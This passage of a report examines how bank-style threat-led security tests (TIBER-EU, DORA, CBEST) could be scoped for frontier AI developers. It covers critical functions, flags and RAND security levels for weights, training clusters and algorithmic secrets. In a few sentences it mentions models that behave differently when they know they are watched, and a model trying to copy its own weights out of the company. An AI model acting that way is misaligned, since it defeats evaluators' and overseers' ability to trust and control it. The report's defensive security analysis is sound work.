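# Scoping threat-led security tests for a frontier AI developer: critical functions, crown jewels and flags

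## Threat-led tests and the assets of a frontier AI developer

A threat-led test is a simulated cyberattack on an organisation's live systems. The organisation tells almost none of its staff and hires attackers to copy the methods of the criminals or state hackers most likely to target it. Banks, insurers, trading venues and payment systems in Europe undergo these tests, some by choice and some because EU law requires it. In EU law, these tests are called threat-led penetration testing (TLPT). The working handbook is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) turned the same method into binding rules for finance.

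Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also hold assets that criminals and governments want, so the method could in principle apply to them. But a bank's test targets payments, settlement and customer accounts, and someone would have to work out the equivalents at an AI company.

### How it differs from a penetration test

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time. A bank might pay a security firm to probe its new mobile app for two weeks, while the app's engineers know the dates and answer questions. The European Commission acknowledges that such tests produce detailed and useful findings about software and its configuration. But they leave out most of what a determined attacker would do. Without touching the app, an attacker might ring the help desk and talk an employee into resetting a password.

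A threat-led test therefore covers people and processes as well as technology. It is covert because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, which changes the result. It runs on live systems because those are what a real attacker would hit. Testing on live systems is dangerous. The ECB lists system crashes, interrupted services, and lost or leaked data among the possible accidents, and asks organisations to check beforehand that they can restore whatever the testers might break. Contracts with the testers also rule out some methods that a real attacker would be willing to use, such as blackmail and bribing employees.

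An organisation learns from a threat-led test where it is weak, then repairs what it can. The test has no pass or fail result and is usually repeated after three years.

### Who takes part

The control team is the small group of insiders who know about the test. They plan it, are responsible for its risks, and can halt it at any time. They also need to be at the top of the escalation chain for security alerts, so that if security staff detect the testers and want to call the police, the request first reaches someone who knows the intrusion is a test.

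A threat intelligence provider, always an outside firm, studies who would plausibly attack the organisation and what those attackers could find out about it, such as leaked passwords, exposed software and staff who post too much about their work. The testers, or red team, then carry out the attack. The ECB strongly prefers external testers, and banks that EU law classes as significant may not use in-house ones.

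The "blue team" is everyone at the organisation and its suppliers who helps defend it and does not know about the test. A public authority assigns a test manager, who follows the work from start to finish, approves the main documents and can refuse to recognise the test if the organisation does not follow the rules.

### From notification to closure

Preparation begins with a written notice from the authority and lasts at most six months. In that time the organisation forms its control team, hires the intelligence provider and the testers, and writes the scope document. This document lists the critical functions under test (activities whose failure would do serious harm), the systems that support them and the testers' preliminary objectives.

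The intelligence work takes roughly four to six weeks. The provider drafts a broad set of scenarios, each describing an attack by a plausible attacker, and the head of the control team picks at least three.

The testers then spend two or three weeks on a detailed plan and at least twelve weeks attacking. They have to get in, move through the network to the critical systems, act on them, and get out. Real attackers may take many months and break laws, but the testers have a deadline and must act legally and ethically, so they often get stuck. When they do, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, if the test manager consents and it is recorded in the log. The control team should not hand over the objective itself or switch off the defences.

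The closure phase starts when the control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers submit their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the defenders submit theirs within ten weeks. The two sides replay the attack together and then try variants that the testers had no time for, an exercise known as purple teaming. A plan for repairs follows, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements. One test takes about fifteen months if the attack lasts the ECB's minimum period and the other stages last their maximum.

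### Flags, crown jewels and three ways to do damage

The ECB uses "flag" to mean an objective that testers must try to achieve in a particular system. A flag differs from a crown jewel, which is an asset whose theft, alteration or loss would do the most harm.

Suppose a school keeps this summer's exam paper, its crown jewel, in a sealed envelope in the head teacher's safe. To test the safe, the head hires someone to break in one night and photograph the envelope. Getting that photograph is the flag. If the burglar succeeds, the head learns that a thief could have taken the paper, without any pupil having seen the questions.

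The same school shows the three ways in which an asset can be compromised. A pupil who reads the paper in advance breaches its *confidentiality*, even if the paper is still in the safe and looks untouched. Changing a question breaches its *integrity*. Burning the paper on the morning of the exam breaches its *availability*, because pupils can no longer sit it. The head's photograph is good evidence about confidentiality, but rather weak evidence about whether someone could swap a page unnoticed and reseal the envelope, which would need its own flag. For the same reason, the ECB requires every test to include at least one scenario for each kind of compromise.

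### Four things worth attacking

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, treats them as the asset to protect first and has become a common source of vocabulary on the subject. RAND argues that stealing the weights lets a thief skip the data, know-how and enormous amount of computing needed to produce them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running stolen weights takes far less. The thief needs hardware, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's design, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief also runs the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

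Weights are terabytes in size, so their theft is easier to notice than the theft of a memo. RAND counts five environments where they need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model.

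A *training cluster* is the linked machines, storage and software on which a developer trains a model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is the work one graphics processor does in a year. A cluster is too large to steal, so the more natural worries are that an attacker stops a training run or, worse, tampers with the data or code so that the run finishes normally but produces a subtly damaged model. An attacker could also use the cluster to reach the model's weights, because checkpoints are kept on its storage.

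*Inference serving* covers the systems that run a finished model for users and the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. These systems have to stay online and answer requests from outside users, which RAND points out limits how far a developer can isolate the model. An attack could take the service down or leave it running with the filters off.

*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes methods for designing and training a model, improving it after training, and running it efficiently. It gives a historical estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight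 months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with enough computers, data and engineers can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

Algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an overheard phone call could leak something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. The study concludes that a developer may not be able to rely on guarding "just a few crown jewels". Because a threat-led test works by placing a flag in a system, algorithmic secrets are the hardest of the four to include in its scope.

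### RAND's attackers and security levels

A test that imitates real attackers needs a way to describe how strong they are. RAND sorts attacking operations by resources and skill into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably withstand OC3. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and from SL2 upwards they include test attacks on the developer's defences or outside reviews of them.

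| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Testing that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who fire at everyone | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews, rewards for reported bugs |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing; an elite outside red team that also plays the insider |
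| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Repeated attempts to steal the weights; testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | An active search for unknown vulnerabilities |

RAND drew up the levels with more than thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it accordingly defined an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

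RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights and set integrity and availability aside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, also mainly about theft, and note that a developer might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. Neither scale covers a training cluster's resistance to sabotage, so even an accurate "SL4" rating describes only part of a developer's security. Both studies also list the routes a thief could take, and these lists are useful for finding gaps in a test's scope.

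### Has anyone tested an AI developer this way?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published threat-led test of an AI developer's own security, and no published scope for one. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because organisations run these tests under code names and guard the reports closely.

Some proposals come close to threat-led testing. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares four ways of raising security at American developers. In the strictest, Congress would pass a law, a new institute within the Department of Commerce would enforce standards meant to withstand hostile states, and "independent government penetration testing" would be one of the checks. In the mildest, developers that wanted government penetration testing would have wider access to it. Either could become a threat-led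 test if the testers worked covertly, followed intelligence about particular attackers and pursued agreed flags, rather than just scanning a list of servers. The same is true of the elite red team in RAND's SL3.

The ECB lets authorities extend its framework beyond finance and mentions telecommunications and utilities as candidates. An AI developer could go through the same process if an authority were willing to act as test manager.

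The term "red-teaming" causes some confusion here because in AI it usually means testing a model's behaviour. Testers might try to coax the model into explaining how to build a weapon, for example, and record what it does. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British government body's related evaluations as measurements of what AI systems can do that may pose risks. A model could do well in all these tests even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

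In both kinds of testing, subjects may behave differently if they know they are being tested. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators struggle to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in real use. Banks don't tell their defenders about tests for much the same reason. The two kinds of testing can also cover the same threat. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model in use inside a company could become an insider threat, for instance by trying to copy its own weights out. A tester playing that attacker would start inside the network, with whatever permissions the company had given the model.

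## How banks go from a critical function to a flag

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), a bank preparing for a threat-led test lists its critical functions, finds the systems that support them, and sets a small number of flags, or objectives for the testers, in those systems. The bank records all this in the scope document, which the intelligence provider later uses to learn what the bank does and which attacks would hurt it.

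The European Commission issued its binding regulation under a wider law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Both take precedence over TIBER-EU where it differs from them, as the ECB acknowledges in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) for the large banks it supervises directly. The differences are small, but a few affect the scope of a test.

### What makes a function critical

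DORA counts a function as "critical or important" if its disruption would materially impair the bank's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if failing to perform it properly would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence terms or financial law. Screening payments for money laundering would probably qualify on legal grounds, even if no customer noticed it had stopped.

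The UK's scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014, four years longer than TIBER-EU. Its unit is the "important business service". The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* defines this as a service that a firm provides to someone else and whose disruption could cause clients "intolerable harm" or threaten the stability of the UK financial system, the firm's own soundness, the protection of policyholders or the orderly functioning of markets.

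So the UK definition leaves out activities that serve nobody outside the firm. A British test would include money-laundering checks as part of the payment service they belong to. But the UK definition covers harm to clients and markets directly, while DORA's is about the bank itself. EU banks consider harm to others at the next stage, when they choose which functions to test.

The form in the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026) from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, uses DORA's definition in one place and still uses an older one in another. The older definition describes a critical function as the "people, processes and technologies" needed for a core service whose disruption could affect financial stability, the institution's soundness, its customers or its market conduct.

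This wording makes it easy to confuse a function with the systems that support it. If a control team lists "the payments server" as a function, it may never ask what else payments depend on. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Scope Specification Template* (2026), which uses the older definition, warns against this confusion. But one of the Norwegian central bank's examples of a critical function is "IT service availability", which sounds a lot like a property of the bank's computers.

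### Choosing the functions to test

The scope document has to list every critical function the bank has identified, including the ones it doesn't want to test. Many banks will already have a business impact analysis, a study of what would happen if each activity stopped, and the ECB lets them start from that. The ECB recommends describing functions broadly and merging related ones. As a rule of thumb, it considers ten per bank enough.

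The bank then decides which of these functions are in scope. The European Commission requires it to consider seven criteria:

1. how critical the function is, and how its failure could affect the financial sector and financial stability, both nationally and across the EU
2. how much the bank's day-to-day business relies on it
3. how easily something else could replace it
4. how closely it connects with other functions
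5. where it is located
6. how far other firms in the sector depend on it
7. any available threat intelligence about it.

Suppose a bank is comparing interbank payments with new mortgages. If its mortgage department went offline for two days, applicants would be annoyed, but they could wait or go to a competitor. If it couldn't pay other banks for two days, those banks might run short of cash they had promised to someone else. Interbank payments are harder to replace and other firms depend on them more, so they belong in the test.

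Most cases are less clear, and the Commission sets no weights or thresholds. It says banks should also consider a function's symbolic or political status, as well as its economic importance. A bank that pays out state pensions might include that function even if the sums were modest, because an attack on pensions would frighten people and make the front pages.

The bank has to explain why each function is in or out of scope. The explanations for leaving functions out are probably more useful, because the authority can challenge them. A test manager can check "customers could apply elsewhere for two weeks", but can hardly check "low priority". The ECB accepts that a large bank may have too many functions for a single test, and lets it leave some out if the document explains why.

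However, a bank only has to explain why it left out functions that it has identified. If it never noticed that twenty smaller firms rely on one of its services, the document can omit that service without explanation and still be complete. An outside list of functions helps a bank find what it missed. Some authorities publish a generic threat landscape, a report on the threats to a country's financial sector, and De Nederlandsche Bank suggests that institutions derive their functions from the ones in its report.

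### Finding the supporting systems

A function like "interbank payments" is too broad to attack, so the bank divides it into subfunctions and lists the systems behind each. In the ECB's example, interbank payments has two subfunctions. Payment services to major financial institutions depend on two systems from SWIFT, the company whose network carries payment instructions between banks. Clearing house operations depend on two clearing systems, called A and B.

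The bank has to justify each function and subfunction. In the example, the ECB reasons that major institutions need interbank payments to maintain liquidity (enough ready money to pay what they owe), and that uninterrupted payments prevent liquidity crises. The bank also has to explain how each system supports the function.

If another company runs a system, the bank must then name that company, because the testers can't lawfully attack a supplier's machines without permission. The ECB recommends that banks include the right to test in their service contracts. The bank must also list the countries where it uses each system. If a critical function operates in several EU countries, their authorities may want to observe the test or send their own test manager.

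The Commission only requires the document to list computer systems. The ECB also includes the people and processes behind a function, I think because thieves can target those too. If two clerks approve every large transfer by phone, a thief will be as interested in the clerks as in the software.

Some systems support several functions. The blank form that comes with the ECB's guidance allows for this by listing one placeholder system under three subfunctions across two functions. A real example is Active Directory, Microsoft's software for controlling who can log in to what. Norges Bank describes it as a service the bank does not function without. An attacker who controls it threatens payments, lending and everything else that staff log in to.

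The list of systems limits what the testers may target, but not the route they take. The ECB lets them use the bank's entire computer infrastructure as an entry point or stepping stone, so they could break in through the canteen's booking page if it led to the payment systems. They may not add targets without authorisation.

### Setting the flags

The ECB asks for at least one flag in every system in scope. In the scope document, the bank describes each flag in general terms and says which kind of damage it covers. The European Commission names four kinds: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity. Authenticity means that a message comes from the sender it names, so a forged payment order would breach it. The ECB's guidance lists only the first three, so a bank following it would presumably treat the forged order as a loss of integrity.

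The ECB also asks what has to happen for a flag to count as reached. The ECB has no short name for this, so this report calls it the "capture condition". The table shows the two flags from the ECB's interbank payments example, followed by two example flags from Norges Bank's template.

| Source | Critical function | System | Kind of damage | Capture condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Interbank payments | SWIFT network infrastructure | Availability | Show the ability to disrupt the internal SWIFT infrastructure, delaying or stopping transactions |
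| ECB | Interbank payments | SWIFT gateway and web access | Integrity | Demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the "accounts receivable" |
| Norges Bank | International payments | SWIFT | All three, marked for the function as a whole | Start a transfer of 1 million kroner |
| Norges Bank | IT service availability | Active Directory | Availability, marked for the function as a whole | Show enough access to carry out a ransomware attack |

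The two SWIFT systems get different flags because they can fail in different ways. The network infrastructure carries payment messages, so the obvious risk is that it stops working. The bank sends and receives those messages through the gateway, where an intruder could redirect payments while everything seemed to work normally.

For the network flag, the testers only have to show that they *could* cause an outage, so the test stays compatible with the ban on deliberately interrupting a critical function. The word "internal" confines the flag to the bank's own side of a network that thousands of institutions share. But the condition doesn't specify what would prove that the testers could cause an outage. An administrator's password for one server might be enough, or they might have to show that the backup server would fail as well. Unless the control team and the test manager settle this beforehand,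 they may argue about it afterwards.

The gateway flag has a similar problem. "Accounts receivable" normally means money that customers owe a business, but here the ECB presumably means the accounts that receive the payments. The wording also leaves unclear whether any money has to move. Norges Bank's version is better because two people reading the system's records would probably agree on whether someone had started a transfer of a million kroner. They might still disagree about a transfer that the bank's fraud checks blocked a minute later.

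The ECB's SWIFT example has no confidentiality flag, although payment messages reveal who is paying whom. That is fine in an illustration, but a bank that copied it would not find out whether a spy could read those messages. A system can have several flags, and the bank has to decide for each system which kinds of damage would threaten the function.

The ECB and Norges Bank differ somewhat on how many flags to set. The ECB wants the scope document to describe all possible flags. Norges Bank asks for at least one per scenario but recommends keeping the number low, because testers who try to capture everything get distracted. It also wants flags to match what the attacker in each scenario is after. These positions are easier to reconcile if the scope document lists candidates from which the bank later chooses. Listing many candidates does little harm, but pursuing them all would use up the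 testers' twelve weeks.

Dutch documents can cause some confusion here, because De Nederlandsche Bank calls the flags themselves "crown jewels".

### Deadlines and signatures

The bank has six months from the authority's notice to submit the scope document, but the European Commission requires a project charter after three months. The charter has to name any critical functions that the bank operates in other EU countries and any that depend on outside technology suppliers, so the bank needs to have identified most of its critical functions by then.

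The ECB sets out who does what for the large banks it supervises. The head of the control team writes the document, and the bank's management body is accountable for it. The test manager advises during the drafting and approves the finished version after consulting the bank's supervisors. The testers and the intelligence provider have no say in the document, and the bank may not have hired them yet. They receive it once they are under contract.

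The management body must also approve the scope, which makes sense because it is accountable for the safe conduct of a test that could break live systems. De Nederlandsche Bank uses one form for both voluntary and compulsory tests, and asks for approval from the control team and a single top executive. In a compulsory test, the executive's signature would not replace the management body's approval. De Nederlandsche Bank also asks that the form be written in language senior managers can understand, with a code name instead of the tested bank's name.

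The authority approves the document if it is complete and allows for what the Commission calls an "appropriate and effective" test. The authority could therefore refuse to approve a document with every section filled in, for example if the bank left out its payment business for a weak reason.

### From a long list to three scenarios

Testers will not necessarily attack everything in the approved scope. First, the intelligence provider proposes scenarios involving different attackers and methods. Under the European Commission's rules, these proposals must target every function in scope. The ECB asks that the scenarios together cover all the functions. The Commission's wording could also mean that each scenario must target every function, but that would be absurd for a bank with ten of them.

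The head of the control team then picks at least three scenarios. The Commission requires the head to consider the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views, whether the testers think each attack is feasible, and the bank's size and risks. The ECB adds strategic considerations, such as which scenarios the bank has faced in past tests. At most one scenario may depart from current intelligence and explore a threat that experts expect in future. The ECB calls this "scenario-X".

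Neither list of considerations includes covering every function. The selected scenarios must cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, but three attacks on the payment business could meet that requirement. The rule that protects breadth applies to the proposed scenarios, and much of that breadth can be lost when the bank selects from them.

The list can shrink quickly. In an invented example, a bank has ten critical functions and puts eight in scope. Each of the eight depends on three systems that no other function uses, and each system has one flag, which makes 24 flags. If the bank chooses three scenarios with two flags each, the testers pursue only six of the 24 and might reach four.

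The ECB openly accepts that some functions in scope may go untested, because the final scenarios depend on the threat intelligence. This makes sense because a real attacker would spend months on one or two objectives, and testers who spread themselves over 24 would not be imitating one. But it means that a scope document makes a test look broader than it was. The authority's attestation at the end is a better guide to what was tested, because the Commission requires it to note any functions in scope that the test did not cover.

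### Changing the flags

The flags in the scope document are preliminary. Once the intelligence report is ready, the control team and the test manager may change them, for example if the most likely attackers turn out to want customer data rather than money. The testers then write the flags for each scenario into their detailed plan, which the control team and the authority approve.

Even after that, the European Commission permits changes to the timeline, scope, target systems and flags if the head of the control team and the test managers approve them and the plan still allows for an effective test. The rule does not require approval from the management body, even though it approved the original scope.

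Flags sometimes need to move during a test. The testers might discover in week five that the bank now sends its urgent payments through a new system that nobody had listed. Moving a flag there would make the test more realistic. But a control team could propose moving a flag because the testers were about to reach it, which would spare the bank an embarrassing finding. The test manager's approval is the main protection against this.

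The reporting rules also require the testers to list the flags they reached, the flags they missed and any deviations from their plan. But this record starts with the approved plan. If the control team and the test manager dropped a flag before the plan was approved, dropping it would not count as a deviation, and someone would have to compare the plan with the original scope document to notice.

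### How the UK divides the work

In the EU, the bank drafts the whole scope and the authority reviews it. In CBEST, as the Bank of England describes it, the regulator writes the first version of the scope document and names the business services to be tested. The firm's control group, the British name for the control team, then proposes the key systems behind each service. It must base its choice on an impact assessment and give its reasons.

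The regulator and the control group then agree on the "compromise actions", what the testers should try to do to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each system. An executive at the firm signs off the final version. The flags come later and are based on the attackers' goals in the intelligence report. In the EU, by contrast, the bank sets preliminary flags before the intelligence provider starts work.

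The UK is also stricter about how testers use the list of compromise actions once it is agreed. They have to consider every action in their plan and rank them in light of the intelligence. The test should cover each service's systems and processes from end to end, unless everyone agrees otherwise. If the testers can't complete the scenarios in time, the Bank of England wants the parties to consider extending the test.

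Letting the regulator name the services has several advantages. The regulator sees many firms at once, so it may know that twenty other firms depend on a small bank's routine back-office service. It also has less reason than the firm does to avoid a service with embarrassing weaknesses. If it names similar services at several firms, it can compare the results, which helps with the anonymised reports on common weaknesses that British regulators share with the industry. But a firm may accept the regulator's list without asking what is missing from it.

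The firm is better placed to choose the systems, because a regulator can know that card payments matter without knowing which of a bank's four hundred servers they depend on. But this gives the firm a lot of power over the test, since it could name the right service and leave out its most fragile system. Requiring the firm to give reasons helps prevent this, as does the testers' duty to report a firm they suspect of rigging the scope. The firm and the regulator agree the compromise actions jointly because the firm knows what its systems can survive and the regulator knows what would hurt everyone else.

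The EU arrangement requires a bank to examine its whole business, justify its omissions in writing, and have its most senior managers approve the result. It also requires less of the authority, which can review a draft without knowing the bank well enough to write one. But people reviewing a draft tend to discuss what is in it, so they may also miss a function that the bank overlooked.

In practice, the two systems are more alike than they look. The ECB wants the test manager involved throughout scoping. In Norway, which uses TIBER, the authorities determine the critical functions themselves, according to Norges Bank. The Bank of England's table of responsibilities makes the control group responsible for producing the scope document and lists the regulator as someone to consult.

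Combining the two approaches might work better than either alone. The regulator would name the functions it expects to see, and the firm would add any the regulator missed and explain in writing why it wanted to leave any out. The regulator would need to know already which services the rest of the sector depends on. Financial regulators have had decades to learn this, but an authority testing its first AI developer would probably have to rely much more on the developer's own list.

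## Deciding which functions of an AI developer are critical

Under the European Commission's rules, every flag has to be in a system that supports a critical function. So if an AI developer decides that training isn't critical, its testers have no target on the training cluster, even if real spies would want to break into it. Simply replacing "bank" with "AI developer" in the financial definitions works for some of what a developer does, but it leaves out much of what attackers want most.

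### A theft that disrupts nothing

The European Union's DORA defines a function as critical if its failure would disrupt a bank's finances or services, or would threaten the bank's compliance with its licence or financial law.

Suppose a spy copies the weights of a developer's best model. The chatbot still answers questions, the training run continues, and customers keep paying. The theft disrupts nothing, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition. A rival's cheap copy might cost the developer revenue a year later, but that loss would come from the theft, not from an interruption.

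The second part seems to come closer to covering stolen weights, because a company that lets a spy copy its weights has clearly done a defective job of guarding them. But the failure must also threaten a financial licence or break financial law, and an AI developer usually doesn't have to worry about either. An authority could substitute AI law for financial law. The list of critical functions would then depend on each country's law, and a developer in a country without such a law could leave its weights out.

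Tests still cover how well banks protect their secrets despite this definition, because the Commission requires at least one scenario that involves a loss of confidentiality. Testers look for those secrets in systems that are already in scope because stopping them would do harm. This works for banks because they mostly keep customer records and payment messages in the systems that run accounts and payments.

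A definition of critical functions based on the harm an outage would cause covers only some copies of an AI developer's model weights. The servers that answer customers hold the current model, and an outage there would be serious, so that copy would be in scope. But suppose the developer finished a better model last week and is keeping it on research storage until launch. If that storage failed for two days, researchers would be inconvenienced, but nobody outside the company would notice. The definition therefore leaves out the new model, even though it is probably worth more to a thief than the current one.

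### Activities with no outside customer

The UK's definition excludes even more, because an important business service has to be provided to someone else. Running a chatbot qualifies, but training and research don't, except perhaps where a developer trains a customised model for a paying client. It is also hard to include them as systems that support the chatbot, because the chatbot depends on training that has already finished and would keep working if the training cluster were destroyed.

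The EU's wording is broader. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, explains in *DORA019*, an official answer to a question about DORA, that the law leaves "function" undefined so that firms can use their own categories. Functions can be activities, services, processes or operations, including support functions that help the core business run, so training and research would both count.

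The functions would still have to be critical. If a developer's training cluster costs $5 million a day, an attacker who stopped it for two weeks would cost the developer $70 million in idle machines, before counting the delayed launch. That would probably be a material loss for most companies. It would be harder to call two weeks without research experiments a material loss, although most algorithmic secrets are in research.

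### Harm to people outside the company

Both definitions also leave out too many of the people who could be harmed. Even the UK's, which includes harm to clients and markets, excludes most of the public. If someone uses a stolen model to plan an attack on a town's water supply, the people at risk may have no connection to the developer.

RAND argues that stealing a model's weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models, names four large-scale risks: helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling major cyberattacks; manipulating large populations or important decision-makers; and humans losing control of a model. It lists a model's vulnerability to theft as a possible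 source of these risks.

The code notes that some of these harms are difficult or impossible to reverse, which is another reason a test based on disruption fits badly. A bank can ask how many hours its payments could be down before the damage became intolerable. Stolen weights have no equivalent time limit, because the developer can't get the copy back.

Other industries have dealt with harm to outsiders for longer. Thieves could steal a drum of dangerous chemicals from a factory without interrupting production, and the danger would be to the people they used the chemicals against. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for lessons about AI. In the strictest approach they outline, developers would have to meet standards intended to prevent "theft, misuse, or compromise". If a developer chose its critical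 functions with those standards in mind, its choice would take theft by a spy into account.

Mitch and colleagues also found that proportionality was a guiding principle of these regimes, meaning that requirements should match an organisation's risk and its ability to meet them. The EU's code applies this principle by exempting a model from its security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one. Stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that wasn't available for free.

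CBEST also has versions for British telecoms companies (TBEST) and government bodies (GBEST). The people who run them would be worth consulting, since they have to choose services whose failure would mostly hurt people outside finance. CBEST is probably easier to adapt to telecoms, because a phone network is plainly a service to other people.

### What existing codes protect

The European Commission's code focuses mostly on weights, which it calls model parameters. A developer that signs it must keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores them. It must also encrypt them, limit who can use them, and set up alerts for when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. These duties apply to "unreleased" parameters and last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The developer must therefore still protect a model that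 customers can use only through a website, as well as an old model that nobody uses.

The code also tells developers to restrict physical access to data centres, check training data for signs of tampering, and review any software that can reach the weights. Its section on insiders covers AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

But its security measures don't name algorithmic secrets. They also don't mention keeping a chatbot online, presumably because a two-day outage wouldn't cause the kinds of catastrophe the code is about. A developer that copied its scope from this list would cover weights well but might leave out its most valuable research.

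The UK has a separate, voluntary code for AI cyber security. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code asks developers to keep a full inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and to protect confidential training data and model weights proportionately. It also asks operators of AI systems to have disaster recovery plans that cover AI-specific attacks.

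These codes mainly list things to protect, while the financial tests begin with what a bank does. An authority adapting the financial method to AI could start with either what a developer needs to protect or what it does.

### Starting from functions

One repair keeps the bank's method and changes the definition. No authority appears to have published a version for AI developers, but it could read something like this:

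A function is critical if an attack that stopped it, corrupted it or copied what it holds would seriously harm the developer, the people who rely on it, or anyone else.

The word "copied" extends the test to cover the theft of weights, and "anyone else" extends it to people near the water supply. A function doesn't need an outside customer to qualify, so training and research can count as critical. The staff canteen's booking page still fails the test.

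The definition only counts harm that follows from an attack on the developer, because its last two words could otherwise make it too broad. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms a user, and a model that writes convincing spam harms people who never used it, but both harms can happen without an attack. Harms from the model's ordinary behaviour are left to the evaluations designed for it.

A developer would also have to estimate how much harm a stolen model could do. Developers that sign the EU's code already have to make a similar estimate. Before putting a model on the market, they must report how its risks with safeguards compare with its risks when evaluators draw out its full abilities. The second figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk from a stolen model, since a thief can remove the safeguards. It may be too low, because a thief can keep working on the model for years, while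 an evaluation team has perhaps a month.

The larger weakness of this approach is that it only finds assets that some current activity uses. Suppose a team gave a contractor a copy of the weights for a short project, and the contractor's server is still running after the project ended. Nobody listing the company's activities would think of that server, and a theft from it is less likely to be noticed because nobody uses it.

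### Starting from crown jewels

Alternatively, the developer can list its most valuable assets first, find every system that holds them, and then find the systems that control access to those systems. For weights, it could start with the register that the EU's code requires. In a hypothetical case, the register lists copies on a training cluster, in three data centres that serve customers, and on a machine used for safety evaluations. When engineers check who can read each copy, they find that one piece of software updates all five locations, so an attacker who controlled it could reach every copy. Although nobody would have listed that software as a crown jewel, it now belongs in the scope.

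The European Union already requires banks to identify all their information assets, map the critical ones, and record how they depend on each other, though banks don't start from this inventory when choosing what to test. DORA defines an information asset as a collection of information, "either tangible or intangible", that is worth protecting. An unpublished training method would fit that definition.

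A team that starts from an inventory of valuable assets can easily omit a service whose value lies in staying online. It can also miss theft that never touches the stored asset.

The clearest example is adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a very large number of answers from a better one. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that this can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use the copy to speed up their own work, and criminals could use it too if the rivals released it openly. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The method is real, but those companies also have a commercial reason to want less copying.

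A developer could guard every file of weights perfectly and still lose much of a model's value if someone trained a copy on its answers. Someone who started from the serving function would be more likely to notice this risk, because the copying happens through the ordinary customer interface. A threat-led test may not be the right tool for it, though. The testers could show that they can collect a large number of answers without anyone stopping them, but they couldn't show how good the copy would be without training it.

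The table compares the approaches on six invented attacks. The verdicts are judgements about how a sensible control team would probably apply each one.

| Attack | EU financial definition | UK financial definition | Functions, including harm to outsiders | Crown jewels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day chatbot outage | Covered | Covered | Covered | Easy to miss |
| Theft of the model customers use | Covered through serving | Covered through serving | Covered | Covered |
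| Theft of a finished model before launch | Probably missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Tampering with training data | Covered if training is critical | Missed | Covered | Covered if the data is on the list |
| Theft of a forgotten copy of the weights | Missed | Missed | Easy to miss | Covered if the inventory finds it |
| Copying a model's abilities from its answers | Possibly covered through serving | Possibly covered through serving | Covered | Easy to miss |

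The two repairs mostly miss different attacks, so using both makes sense. A developer could start from functions, because authorities already know how to review that structure. It could then trace each crown jewel back to the systems that hold it. If it found a system that no function covered, such as the contractor's server, it would either add that system to a function or explain the omission.

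Identifying critical functions before crown jewels helps somewhat. If the developer began with the crown jewels, it would have a long list of servers and would then have to invent functions to fit them. Senior managers would struggle to tell whether that list was complete, but they could probably notice if training were missing from a list of the company's main activities.

### Four critical functions

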